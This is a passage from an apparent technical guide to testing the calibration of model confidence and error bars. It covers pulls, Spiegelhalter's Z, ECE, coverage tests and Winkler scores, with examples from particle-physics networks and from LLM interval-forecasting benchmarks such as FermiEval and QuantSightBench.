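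The problems were not fully independent, since two of the nine solutions shared one argument and three shared another. A harsh assumption would be that all the problems came in groups of three with the same stated probability, and that the model always solved all or none of each group. If so, the variance would triple and the pull would fall from 10.1 to 5.8, which is still strong evidence of overconfidence. Another limitation is that the chance of solving a conjecture depends on the effort allowed, which the researchers did not fix for each problem.

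The stated probabilities were still somewhat useful for choosing problems. A randomly chosen solved conjecture had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. A pull can't measure this ranking because it compares only totals.

### Spiegelhalter's Z statistic

Another way to limit cancellation is to give more weight to confident answers. Spiegelhalter (1986), in *Probabilistic prediction in patient management and clinical trials*, introduced a statistic that does this without bins. It compares the observed Brier score, B, with the score that the stated probabilities imply. The manual for Stata's *brier* command gives the formulas:

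E(B) = (1 / N) × Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Var(B) = (1 / N²) × Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ)²

Z = (B − E(B)) / √Var(B)

On the 400 held-out answers, the observed Brier score is 0.106, the expected score is 0.090 and the standard deviation is 0.012, so Z = 1.3. On the shifted answers, Z = (0.186 − 0.090) / 0.012 = 8. These match the pulls because every answer has the same confidence. Rearranging the formula shows what happens when confidences differ:

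Z = Σ(2pᵢ − 1)(pᵢ − yᵢ) / √Σ(2pᵢ − 1)²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

This is a pull in which each answer has a weight of 2p − 1, which is 0.8 at 90%, 0.2 at 60% and zero at 50%. An ordinary pull gives every answer a weight of 1, and a binned pull gives a weight of 1 inside the bin and 0 outside it. The result that Lai and colleagues describe covers all of these tests, since it allows any weights that depend only on information available before the outcome.

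A positive Z means that the Brier score is worse than the stated probabilities imply, usually because they are too extreme. Above 50%, a positive Z indicates overconfidence, and Z has the same sign as the pull. Below 50%, the weight is negative, so a positive Z means that the stated probabilities are too low. *Using Machine Learning to Evaluate the Value of Genetic Liabilities*, a study of hypertension, interprets a positive Z as a sign that predicted probabilities are too high. That is correct only above 50%, and many disease risks are below that. Koziol simulated events that were 5 percentage points more likely than predicted. Z was generally positive for predictions between 0 and 45% and negative for those between 50% and 95%.

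Stata's p-value is the probability of a Z at least as high as the one observed, so strong underconfidence produces a p-value close to 1. A tester who looks only for small p-values would miss it, but a two-sided test avoids this problem. In the Stata manual's example, a pundit forecasts a team's chance of winning each of 20 basketball games. The forecasts imply 9.6 wins, but the team wins 13, for a pull of −1.7. Z is only −0.6, with a reported p-value of 0.74, because Z gives little weight to forecasts near 50% and reverses the sign for forecasts below 50%.

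Z can miss errors of its own. In the following table, Model A is the one whose overall pull was zero, and Model B makes a different pair of errors:

| 200 answers at 60% and 200 at 90% | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers at 60% | 140 | 160 |
| Right answers at 90% | 160 | 170 |
| Overall pull | 0 | −3.7 |
| Pulls at 60% and 90% | −2.9, +4.7 | −5.8, +2.4 |
| Chi-squared | 30.6 | 38.9 |
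| Spiegelhalter's Z | 3.3 | 0 |

Model B is underconfident by 20 points at 60% and overconfident by 5 points at 90%. Z gives the second error four times the weight, so the two cancel exactly. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* warns that different calibration tests can disagree on the same data. *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated* (Cockayne, Graham and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about methods that output whole probability distributions, and suggests checking several features of the output together.

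A tester can reasonably use the overall pull, the chi-squared test and Z on the same answers. At a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 15%. A threshold of 1.7% for each lowers that maximum to about 5%.

Comparing Brier scores can't replace computing Z, because the forecasts with the better Brier score can have the larger Z. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* tested forecasts of whether repeated experiments would give significant results. One forecasting method had a Brier score of 0.193 on 31 studies in experimental philosophy and 0.271 on 18 in experimental economics. The philosophy score was better, but Z was 3.3 for philosophy and 2.5 for economics. The philosophy forecasts implied a Brier score even lower than 0.193.

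### Strength of evidence and size of the gap

A pull measures how strongly the data count against the stated confidence, while ECE measures how large the gap is. If every answer has confidence p and accuracy is lower by d, the pull is d × √N / √(p(1 − p)), so it grows with the square root of the number of answers. ECE stays the same:

| Answers at 90% | Right answers | ECE | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
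| 100 | 88 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| 400 | 352 | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| 2,500 | 2,200 | 0.02 | 3.3 |
| 40,000 | 35,200 | 0.02 | 13.3 |

A pull of 0.7 or 13.3 doesn't by itself show how well calibrated a model is, because a pull also depends on the number of answers. With 40,000 answers, even a gap of half a percentage point gives a pull of 3.3. Lai and colleagues make this criticism of Spiegelhalter's test. No real forecaster states every probability exactly right, so a large enough sample will reveal a statistically significant departure from perfect calibration without showing whether it matters.

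The conjecture study and the shifted 400-answer batch have similar pulls, at 10.1 and 8, but Khaitan and colleagues report an ECE of 0.513 for the study, compared with 0.12 for the batch. The study's gap is about four times as large, but it used about a fifth as many cases. Within the study, the pull falls from 6.2 in the lowest confidence band to 3.4 in the 80–89% band, although the gaps are similar, at 48 and 45 percentage points. This is mainly because the higher band has only 8 conjectures, while the lowest has 42.

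A report therefore needs both numbers. A signed gap with an interval is also useful, because ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low. For the 400-answer batches, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 2 points on the held-out data (95% interval −1 to 5) and 12 points on the shifted data (8 to 16).

Sample size also matters when people use Z to compare models. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* ranks 21 classifiers on 30 two-class tasks by the absolute value of Z, partly because Z needs no bins. Ranking classifiers tested on the same cases avoids the sample-size problem, but using a fixed cutoff such as 1.96 does not, because a classifier with a small, constant error will pass on a small test set and fail on a large one.

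ECE has its own sampling noise, and even a perfectly calibrated model usually has an ECE above zero on a finite sample. Haußmann and colleagues measured its variation on the two-moons problem, in which a classifier has to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They removed a central square from the training data and compared five versions of a small neural network. Each was tested on 1,000 held-out points in each of ten runs with different random seeds. The table gives the average and standard deviation over the runs:

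| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.063 ± 0.009 | 0.066 ± 0.024 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.060 ± 0.009 | 0.052 ± 0.019 |
| Ensemble trained to be diverse | 0.057 ± 0.010 | 0.041 ± 0.010 |
| Approximate Bayesian network | 0.049 ± 0.008 | 0.032 ± 0.010 |
| Bayesian network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.047 ± 0.007 | 0.032 ± 0.009 |

The standard deviation is 14% to 18% of the average for the Brier score and 24% to 37% for ECE. ECE varies this much even though the bins hold equal numbers of points, which should reduce the effect of where the bin edges fall. Haußmann and colleagues attribute the difference to ECE's sensitivity to the particular test sample and consider the Brier score a more stable basis for comparing models. Some of the variation may reflect real differences in calibration between networks trained with different seeds.

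The noise is large enough to reverse comparisons based on one run. The ordinary ensemble's average ECE is 0.014 lower than the single network's. If the runs are independent and roughly Gaussian, the single network would still have the lower ECE in about a third of comparisons between one run of each. The Brier score is no better at separating these two methods, because their averages differ by only 0.003.

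### More than two classes

With several classes, the simplest approach is to test only the model's chosen answer. If an image classifier gives 60% to "cat", 30% to "dog" and 10% to "fox", its stated confidence in "cat" is 60%, and the earlier formulas apply unchanged. This approach doesn't test the other two probabilities.

To test them all, the tester computes a pull for each class k from the probabilities pᵢₖ and the number of cases nₖ that truly belong to it:

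pullₖ = (Σᵢpᵢₖ − nₖ) / √Σᵢpᵢₖ(1 − pᵢₖ)

Suppose the classifier gives those same three probabilities to each of 300 images, which turn out to show 165 cats, 90 dogs and 45 foxes:

| Class | Expected | Observed | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 180 | 165 | +1.8 |
| Dog | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Fox | 30 | 45 | −2.9 |

A positive pull now means that the model gives the class too much probability overall. On a multiple-choice test, the same calculation with the option letters as classes would show whether a model gives "A" too much probability.

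These pulls are not independent. The expected and observed counts both total 300, so an excess in one class means a shortfall elsewhere. Adding the squared pulls would give 11.5 and count the same 15 images twice. When every case has the same probabilities, the correct statistic is Pearson's chi-squared, the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected. Here it is 1.25 + 0 + 7.5 = 8.75 with two degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of classes, and chance would produce a value at least this large about 1.3% of the time. When the probabilities differ between images, the tester has to include the covariances between classes, which are −Σᵢpᵢⱼpᵢₖ for classes j and k.

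The size of the error needs a separate measure here too. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* includes the absolute difference between mean probability and observed frequency, averaged over the classes. In the example it is (0.05 + 0 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.033. Both this measure and the class pulls can miss errors that cancel within a class, so a thorough test also bins each class by its stated probability. With 1,000 classes and ten bins each, that makes 10,000 pulls. About 27 would be beyond ±3 by chance even if every probability were accurate and every bin were large enough for the Gaussian approximation.

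## Pull tests for numerical predictions

A single right-or-wrong answer gives a pull with only two possible values. When a model predicts a number, its error can have any size, so a histogram of individual pulls becomes useful.

Suppose a model estimates from a photograph that someone is 41 years old, with an error bar of 4 years. If the person is 35, the pull is the error divided by the error bar, (41 − 35) / 4 = +1.5. The same calculation works for the distance to an object in a picture or the energy of a particle in a detector. If the errors are Gaussian and the error bars are accurate, the pulls from many predictions should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or width, of 1. A positive pull here only means that the prediction was too high. Overconfidence makes the width greater than 1, because the error bars are too small for the errors.

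### From a 90% interval to an error bar

A language model asked for a quantity usually gives a range. A Gaussian has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide:

error bar = (upper limit − lower limit) / 3.29

If a model's 90% interval for the length of a river is 1,200 to 1,530 km, the midpoint is 1,365 km and the error bar is 330 / 3.29 ≈ 100 km. A true length of 1,240 km gives a pull of about +1.2.

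Under a Gaussian assumption, the standard deviation is the width of a 50% interval divided by 1.35, or the width of a 95% interval divided by 3.92. A tester who has asked for both 50% and 90% intervals can check this assumption, because the 90% interval should be about 2.4 times as wide as the 50% interval. If it is only 1.5 times as wide, the two intervals imply different standard deviations, and it is safer to count how often each one contains the true value.

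Some quantities need a logarithmic scale. Suppose the interval for a festival's attendance is 100 to 10,000 and the true figure is 4,000. On an ordinary scale, the midpoint is 5,050, the error bar is about 3,010 and the pull is +0.35. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the interval runs from 2 to 4, the midpoint is 3 (an attendance of 1,000), the error bar is 0.61 and the pull is −0.99. Both the size and the sign of the pull depend on the scale, so the tester should choose the scale before seeing the results.

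### Reading the histogram

| Feature of the pulls | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| Mean above or below 0 | Predictions are too high or too low on average |
| Width above 1 | Error bars are too small |
| Width below 1 | Error bars are too large |
| More extreme values than a Gaussian | A few errors are far larger than their error bars |
| Several peaks | Groups of cases have different biases, or the errors are not random |

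The mean and the width need separate checks, because the width measures the spread around the mean. Pulls with a width of 1 and a mean of 1 pass a test of the width, but the truth is within one error bar of the prediction only 48% of the time.

With n independent cases and Gaussian pulls of width 1, the mean has a standard error of 1/√n and the width has one of about 1/√(2n). For 200 cases these are 0.07 and 0.05. For another width w, both standard errors are w times as large. Suppose the age model gives these results on 200 held-out photographs and on 200 scans of old prints:

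| | Held-out data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pull | 0.04 ± 0.07 | 0.15 ± 0.13 |
| Pull width | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.90 ± 0.10 |
| Truth within one error bar, if Gaussian | 67% | 40% |
| Truth within the 90% interval, if Gaussian | 89% | 61% |

The held-out width is less than one standard error above 1, so it is consistent with accurate error bars. On the shifted data, the width is far above 1, and the errors are almost twice as large as stated. The truth lies within one error bar of the prediction 40% of the time instead of 68%. Neither mean is clearly different from 0, so there is no good evidence of bias.

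A single outlier can greatly increase the width (standard deviation) of the pulls. If 199 pulls have a width of 1 and one more pull has a value of 10, the width of all 200 is 1.22, more than four standard errors above 1. Half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles is a more stable measure. Comparing it with the standard deviation shows whether the excess width comes from the tails, in which case a Gaussian may be the wrong shape.

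Errors in the error bars can also cancel in the overall width. If half the pulls have a width of 0.6 and the other half 1.28, the overall width is 1.00, although every error bar is wrong. The tester should check the width within groups, as with right-or-wrong answers, and also within separate ranges of the error bar. With 50 cases in a group, the standard error of the width is 0.10.

### How a network learns an error bar

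A network can learn to output both a prediction and an error bar, even though the training data contain only the right answers. The usual method treats each target y as a draw from a Gaussian whose mean μ is the prediction and whose standard deviation σ is the error bar. Training then minimises the average of

loss = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

The first term penalises errors that are large compared with the error bar, and the second penalises large error bars. If the error is 2, the loss is 2.00 for σ = 1, 1.19 for σ = 2 and 1.51 for σ = 4. For a single case, the loss is lowest when the error bar equals the size of the error. When many cases have inputs that the network can't distinguish, the best error bar is their root-mean-square error.

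This loss makes pulls on the training data a poor test. Suppose someone multiplies every error bar by a factor T. Apart from a constant, the average loss becomes

(average squared pull) / (2T²) + log T

which is lowest when T² equals the average squared pull. If training has already found the best overall scale for the error bars, then T = 1, and so the average squared pull on the training data is 1 as well. Only new data can show whether the error bars are still the right size.

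The loss can also keep a network from improving its worst predictions. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2026), in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, explain that the loss corrects a prediction in proportion to its error divided by σ². For the same error, a case with σ = 4 has one sixteenth the influence of a case with σ = 1. The network may learn a large error bar where it could have learned a better prediction. They tried a reformulated loss meant to prevent this, but on data without noise it gave the least accurate predictions of the three losses they compared. With uniform noise of 5%, it did about as well as the standard version.

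### Uncertainty from noise and from finite data

One network trained this way gives no error bar for the uncertainty in its own fitted weights. To estimate that, researchers compare several networks. They can train an ensemble from different random starting points, or train a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution for each weight, and draw many sets of weights from it. The total variance then has two parts:

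σ²_total = σ²_syst + σ²_stat

Here σ²_syst is the average of the variances that the networks output, and σ²_stat is the variance of their predictions. If three networks predict 10, 11 and 12, each with an error bar of 2, then σ²_syst = 4 and σ²_stat = 1, so the total error bar is √(4 + 1) ≈ 2.2.

*Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties* (Bahl, Elmer and colleagues, 2024) calls the first part systematic and the second statistical. The systematic part comes from noise in the targets and the limits of the network, and it levels off at a fixed value as the training set grows. The statistical part comes from having finite training data and shrinks towards zero. Machine-learning researchers more often divide uncertainty into "aleatoric" (noise in the data) and "epistemic" (limits of the model), but the two divisions don't match exactly. For example, the uncertainty from a network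 that is too small is epistemic, but it counts as systematic because more data will not remove it. The split between systematic and statistical is unreliable for small training sets.

The 2024 study checked the systematic part by adding Gaussian noise of known size to its training targets. The median learned error bar was about 0.5% of the predicted value with no added noise, 5.1% with 5% noise, and 10.4% with 10% noise. In an ensemble trained without the learned-variance loss, the error bars rose only from about 0.7% with no added noise to 1.4% with 10% noise, because the networks could all predict nearly the same average even when the targets were very noisy.

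### Noisy targets and the noise-free truth

The two parts of the uncertainty need different tests. The systematic pull compares the prediction with a noisy target and divides by σ_syst. The statistical pull compares it with the noise-free truth and divides by σ_stat. Suppose the targets scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 5, the network's own errors have a standard deviation of 1, and both error bars are correct:

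| Pull width | Divided by σ_syst = 5 | Divided by σ_stat = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with noisy targets | 1.02 | 5.1 |
| Compared with the noise-free truth | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Only the 1.02 and the 1.0 come from matching comparisons. The 5.1 would wrongly suggest severe overconfidence, and the 0.2 would wrongly suggest error bars five times too large. Dividing by the total error bar, √26, removes the slight excess in the 1.02.

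The same mistake is easy to make when a model estimates depth from photographs. Suppose the model learns from a cheap sensor's readings, and a tester checks it against an accurate laser scan. A pull width well below 1 would show that the error bars include sensor noise that the laser scan doesn't have. The error bars could still be the right size for predicting the sensor's next reading.

The statistical pull requires the truth, so it usually requires simulated data. The ensemble's average prediction can't replace the truth, because the networks' differences from that average determine σ_stat. Pulls computed that way have a width of about 1 however wrong the networks are.

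### Energy in the ATLAS calorimeter

ATLAS is a detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Its calorimeter absorbs particles and records signals in nearly 200,000 cells, which software groups into clusters. The signal differs from the deposited energy because some of the energy produces no signal and other collisions at about the same time add to the signal. In *Precision calibration of calorimeter signals in the ATLAS experiment*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2025) trained a Bayesian network to predict the ratio of signal to deposited energy, with an error bar, for each cluster. The network used 15 features, including the strength, timing, position and shape of the signal.

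The data were 14.5 million simulated clusters, with 8.7 million for training and 5.3 million for testing. The simulation provides the true deposited energy, but the ratio is still a noisy target because the signal fluctuates. With this much training data, the statistical uncertainty was negligible. The pulls used the logarithm of the ratio, which the network had learned to predict.

The pulls were centred close to 0 and followed a Gaussian in the middle, with a width below 1. The error bars were therefore somewhat too large, which the collaboration describes as conservative. An ensemble of 50 networks, trained with an added term that pushes their predictions apart, gave error bars that mostly agreed with the Bayesian network's to within about 10%. This agreement makes it less likely that the error bars are a quirk of one method, but it doesn't show that they are the right size, since the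 ensemble's pulls were also too narrow.

Most of the clusters with exceptionally large error bars were in or near thin scintillators between the central and end sections of the calorimeter. These scintillators mainly register particles produced in the surrounding uninstrumented material, so their signals are a poor guide to the energy deposited in them. The network had learned to give large error bars where physicists would expect them.

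The pull test excluded some difficult clusters. About 3% of all clusters had such large ratios of signal to energy that none of the networks could learn them, so the collaboration trained another network to identify and remove them from both the training and test data. The share of such clusters rose from 0.2% without overlapping collisions to nearly 10% at the highest level of overlap. The reported pulls therefore apply only to simulated clusters that pass this filter.

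### Scattering amplitudes

Scattering amplitudes determine how often a particle collision produces a particular result. Calculating them precisely can be slow, so physicists train neural networks as fast substitutes. The calculation gives the same answer each time, which means the targets have no noise unless researchers add some. Without added noise, any error must come from the network or its training.

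In *Loop Amplitudes from Precision Networks* (2022), Badger, Butter and colleagues trained a small Bayesian network on 90,000 amplitudes for collisions that produce two photons and a gluon, and tested it on 870,000 others. Most predictions were within a few tenths of a percent of the truth. But the pulls had a slightly positive mean, so the network tended to predict amplitudes that were too high. Too many pulls were also more than about two standard deviations from the mean.

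They then used the pulls to guide further training. Giving more weight to training cases with extreme pulls narrowed the distribution. In a second step, they repeatedly added copies of the 200 cases with the largest error bars. This removed the bias and improved predictions for the largest amplitudes, but the error bars became unreliable on new data. The error bars still covered the errors on the training data, so testing on those data alone would not have revealed the problem.

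The two later studies used 1.1 million amplitudes for the same process, normally with 70% for training, 10% for choosing the best network and 20% for testing. In the 2024 study, Bahl and colleagues found that single networks and Bayesian networks had systematic pulls close to a standard Gaussian at every noise level they showed. Very small networks did worse, and with one hidden layer, the pulls for the smallest and largest amplitudes clearly departed from a Gaussian.

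#### Why averaged ensembles failed

The ensembles failed the pull test on data without noise. Each network had accurate error bars by itself, but averaging the networks' predictions and error bars made the distribution of pulls too narrow, and adding more networks narrowed it further. The best single correction was to multiply every error bar by 0.27, so the originals were nearly four times too large.

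Averaging several networks' predictions reduces the error, but averaging their error bars doesn't shrink the error bar to match. Suppose 16 networks have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, and each correctly gives an error bar of 1. Their average prediction has an error of 1/√16 = 0.25, but the average error bar is still 1, so the pull width is 0.25 instead of 1. This problem largely disappears when the targets are noisy, because the same noise enters every network's error and averaging can't remove it.

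Dividing the error bar by √16 works only if the networks' errors are fully independent. If each network has a typical independent error of 1 and all 16 also share an error of 0.3, the average prediction has a typical error of √(0.3² + 0.25²) = 0.39, but the reduced error bar is about 0.26. In the 2026 study, Bahl and colleagues found that this correction made the error bars too small. They also measured a shared bias directly. Networks with one hidden layer of 32 units overestimated 55.5% of the amplitudes, and averaging the whole ensemble left that figure unchanged. Networks with three layers of 128 units overestimated 50.2%.

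Their solution was to train a further network to predict the error bar of the averaged prediction. This gave well-calibrated pulls for small ensembles, but with about 100 networks or more, the pulls formed two peaks near −1 and +1. At that size, averaging had removed most of the random error, leaving a bias that depended on the input in a regular way. The extra network could learn the size of that bias and output it as the error bar, which makes every pull either −1 or +1.

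In the extreme case, half the pulls are +1 and half are −1. Their mean is 0 and their width is exactly 1, which are the ideal values, but the errors are not Gaussian. An interval slightly narrower than one error bar on each side would never contain the truth, and a slightly wider one always would. A tester has to look at the histogram, or check intervals at several confidence levels, to see this.

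#### A fault that the total pull can hide

The 2024 study also tested statistical error bars separately, using its most accurate type of network. With 10% of the training data, both the Bayesian network and the ensemble gave reasonably accurate statistical error bars. With all the training data, the ensemble's error bars were still accurate, but the Bayesian network's were about half the size they should have been. The Bayesian network's systematic error bars were accurate throughout.

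A pull that uses the total error bar could easily miss this. Suppose the systematic error is five times the correct statistical error, and a network predicts a statistical error half the correct size. The total pull width rises only from 1 to √(26 / 25.25) ≈ 1.015. Detecting that difference at three standard errors would take about 21,000 cases, while a pull that uses only the statistical error would have a width of 2.

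#### Noise and gaps in one region

Most of these tests added the same relative noise everywhere. In the 2026 study, the researchers also added noise only in a narrow range of collision energies around 200 GeV. The ensemble's error bars rose by almost exactly the right amount inside that range and returned to normal outside it. When the noise instead grew steeply towards 200 GeV, the pulls near that energy were too narrow for all three methods compared: ensembles, Bayesian networks and evidential regression, in which a single network outputs both parts of the uncertainty without sampling.

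Finally, they removed all examples within 40 GeV of 200 GeV from the training data but not from the test data. A good statistical error bar should grow in such a gap. The ensemble's error bars grew there and returned to normal outside it. The Bayesian network's also grew in the gap but stayed high at other energies. Evidential regression gave nearly the same error bars everywhere. All three methods still predicted accurately in the gap because the amplitude changes little across it, which let them interpolate. With a less regular amplitude, evidential regression's unchanged error bars could have been much too small.

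## Coverage tests for intervals and prediction sets

Coverage tests count how often the truth lies inside the interval. They assume nothing about the shape of the errors, so they catch faults that the mean and width of the pulls can miss, such as every pull being either −1 or +1. They also work on the ranges that language models write, which don't need to be converted into error bars first.

### The procedure

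The tester fixes a nominal level, such as 90%, and counts the intervals that contain the truth. Suppose the age model from the last section gives 90% intervals for its 200 held-out photographs, and 178 of them (89%) contain the person's real age. If the true coverage is 90% and the cases are independent, the observed share has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points, so 89% is consistent with 90% coverage. For the 200 scans of old prints, only 122 intervals (61%) contain the real age, which is 29 points, or nearly 14 standard errors, below the nominal level.

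This standard error is right for testing the 90% claim, but a report should also give a range for the actual coverage. Putting the observed share into the same formula works badly for small samples. If all 20 intervals in a sample contain the truth, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 84% to 100% in that case. In simulations with 15 yes-or-no results, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that 95% intervals based on the t distribution contained the true rate 72% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson intervals.

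The tester then repeats the count at other levels. The last column of this table shows a model whose pulls are all −1 or +1:

| Nominal coverage | Standard error | Held-out data | Shifted data | Pulls all ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 points | 48.5% | 27.5% | 0% |
| 90% | 2.1 points | 89% | 61% | 100% |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 94.5% | 70% | 100% |
| 99% | 0.7 points | 99% | 82.5% | 100% |

On the shifted data, coverage rises with the confidence level but is too low at every level, as expected for Gaussian errors when the error bars are too small by a constant factor. In the last column, testing only at 90% would suggest that the intervals are merely too wide. The rows all use the same 200 cases, so they are not independent evidence.

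The last step is to repeat the count within slices of the data, such as subjects, ranges of predicted age, or narrow and wide intervals. As with right-or-wrong answers, each slice needs enough cases. The slices should depend only on what was known before the outcome. Suppose the model predicts an age of 41 with an accurate error bar of 4 years for many people. The 90% interval is 34.4 to 47.6, so a slice of the people in this group whose true age is over 48 would have zero coverage, even though the error bars are right.

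Haußmann and colleagues define coverage as an average over training data, the randomness of training and new cases, so the 90% strictly applies to the whole procedure. A test of one trained network measures that network's coverage, which could change with retraining. They also point out that correct coverage doesn't rule out bias, since wide enough intervals can make up for predictions that are always too high.

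### Width and the Winkler interval score

A forecaster could get exactly 90% coverage by giving absurdly wide intervals for 90% of questions and deliberately wrong ones for the rest. The Winkler interval score guards against this by combining width with a penalty for misses. For an interval from L to U with nominal coverage 1 − α,

score = (U − L) + (2 / α) × (distance from the truth to the interval)

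The distance is zero if the truth is inside the interval, and lower scores are better. At 90%, α is 0.1 and the multiplier, 2/α, is 20. An interval of 35 to 47 years scores 12, its width, if the person is 41. If the person is 50, which is 3 years above the interval, it scores 12 + 20 × 3 = 72.

The multiplier makes honest intervals the best strategy. Raising the upper limit by a small amount adds that amount to every score, but saves 20 times as much whenever the truth is higher still. The change is worthwhile as long as the truth exceeds the upper limit more than one time in 20. The expected score is therefore lowest when 5% of outcomes fall above the interval and 5% below. If the age model's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4 years, the average scores are:

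| 90% intervals | Coverage | Width | Average penalty | Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the right width | 59% | 6.6 | 18.5 | 25.1 |
| Right width | 90% | 13.2 | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Twice the right width | 99.9% | 26.3 | 0.0 | 26.3 |

Overconfidence and underconfidence can produce similar scores, so the score doesn't replace the coverage figure. The score also depends on the units. When questions range from percentages to populations, the largest quantities would dominate the average, so testers usually compute the score on logarithms.

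### FermiEval: intervals for orders of magnitude

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. The answers are whole powers of ten, such as 10¹³ for the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania. The researchers used 500 questions for training and 500 for testing. The prompt allowed brief reasoning and asked for two whole-number exponents as the ends of an interval at a stated confidence level of 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8%.

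The main models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok. The paper names Grok-3-mini in its description of the models but lists Grok 4 Fast (non-reasoning) in its results, so it is unclear which one produced the figures. Averaged over the models, nominal 99% intervals contained the truth about 65% of the time. Three smaller open-weight models were also overconfident.

Rounding to whole exponents can't explain the shortfall, because the narrowest whole-number interval that holds at least 90% of a model's probability often holds more, which should raise coverage. Errors in the answer key would lower coverage, and the reference answers are approximate, but about a third of them would have to be badly wrong to explain coverage of 65%.

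Coverage also barely changed with the requested level. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 63% at a nominal 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%, each with a standard error of about 2 points. If the errors were Gaussian and the intervals were too narrow by a constant factor, chosen to give 63% coverage at the 90% level, coverage would rise to 71% at 95% and 84% at 99%.

#### The truncated-distribution explanation

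Epstein and colleagues propose that a model has a reasonable distribution for the answer but uses only part of it in any one response, which they call a "perception tunnel". In each response, the model treats a randomly placed slice containing a share β of the total probability as the whole distribution.

Suppose a model's full distribution is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and β is 0.65. In one response it might use the slice from 10 to 75, and in another the slice from 30 to 95. Asked for a 90% interval, it gives the middle 90% of the slice, which is about 13 to 72 the first time and 33 to 92 the second. Either interval contains 0.9 × 0.65 = 58.5% of the full distribution. In general,

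coverage = β × nominal level

so coverage can never exceed β, however high the requested level. This fits the results for GPT-4o-mini, but so does a simpler explanation, which is that the model ignores the requested level and writes the same interval each time:

| Coverage at a nominal level of | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed for GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 59% | 64% |
| Gaussian errors, intervals too narrow by a constant factor | 63% | 71% | 84% |
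| Truncated distribution, β = 0.65 | 59% | 62% | 64% |
| Same interval at every level | 62% | 62% | 62% |

The data are strong evidence against the constant factor but cannot distinguish between the last two rows, which each have a free parameter fitted to the results.

Asking the same question many times would be a better test. If β is 0.65, the lower limits of 90% intervals should vary between responses from about the 3rd to the 38th percentile of the model's full distribution. A model that gave nearly the same interval every time would contradict the theory. Epstein and colleagues did not run this experiment, but they prove that under their theory, the 5th percentile of the lower limits and the 95th percentile of the upper limits would converge on the correct 90% interval, whatever the value of β.

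GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities provide some indirect evidence for the theory. The model was prompted for a single whole-number exponent, and intervals were built from the probabilities of its 20 most likely first tokens. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels. The model's probabilities were therefore more spread out than its written intervals, although the two prompts differed in other ways. At the 90% level, the intervals widened by more than the extra coverage justified, and the Winkler score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3.

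### QuantSightBench: forecasts of future quantities

FermiEval used small models and questions with fixed answers. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 larger models on 1,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles. The outcomes were dated between September 2025 and January 2026, after every model's documented knowledge cutoff. In the main test, a model could search a fixed collection of about 320,000 news articles any number of times before giving a 90% interval.

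| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

With 1,000 questions, the standard error at a true coverage of 90% is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.95 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, falls 10.9 points short of 90%, which is more than 11 standard errors if the questions are independent. They probably aren't, since several articles can report the same event. But even if the questions came in groups of 15 that were either all covered or all missed, the shortfall would still be about 3 standard errors.

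Some questions may also have been easier than real forecasts. One of the paper's examples asks how much annual climate finance developed countries have agreed to provide by 2035, which they set at $300 billion in November 2024. Questions that a model can answer from memory should raise its coverage, so coverage of unknown quantities could be even lower.

Differences between neighbouring models are less certain. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 are 0.7 points apart, well within the sampling error, and GPT-5.1 had the better Winkler score, computed on logarithms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both low coverage and a relatively poor Winkler score, which Qin and Andriushchenko attribute to wide intervals that still missed many outcomes.

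#### Magnitude and retrieval steps

For true values between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80%. For values above 100,000, most were below 65% and several were below 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble judging scale. But these results group questions by true value, and an unexpectedly large outcome is more likely both to fall outside the interval and to be placed in a high-value group. This effect is probably modest when questions differ in scale by factors of thousands, but grouping them by the model's own median forecast would avoid it.

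Coverage also fell as the number of retrieval steps rose, from about 86% after one step to 65% after five, averaged over all models. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that models search more when a question is harder, so the extra searches may not have caused the misses. It is fair to test coverage separately for each number of steps, because that number is known before the model answers. A well-calibrated model would give wider intervals for harder questions and keep its coverage near 90%. These models gave wider intervals when their errors were larger, but not wide enough. Part of the fall may come from differences between models, if the less well calibrated ones searched more.

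#### Requested level and reasoning effort

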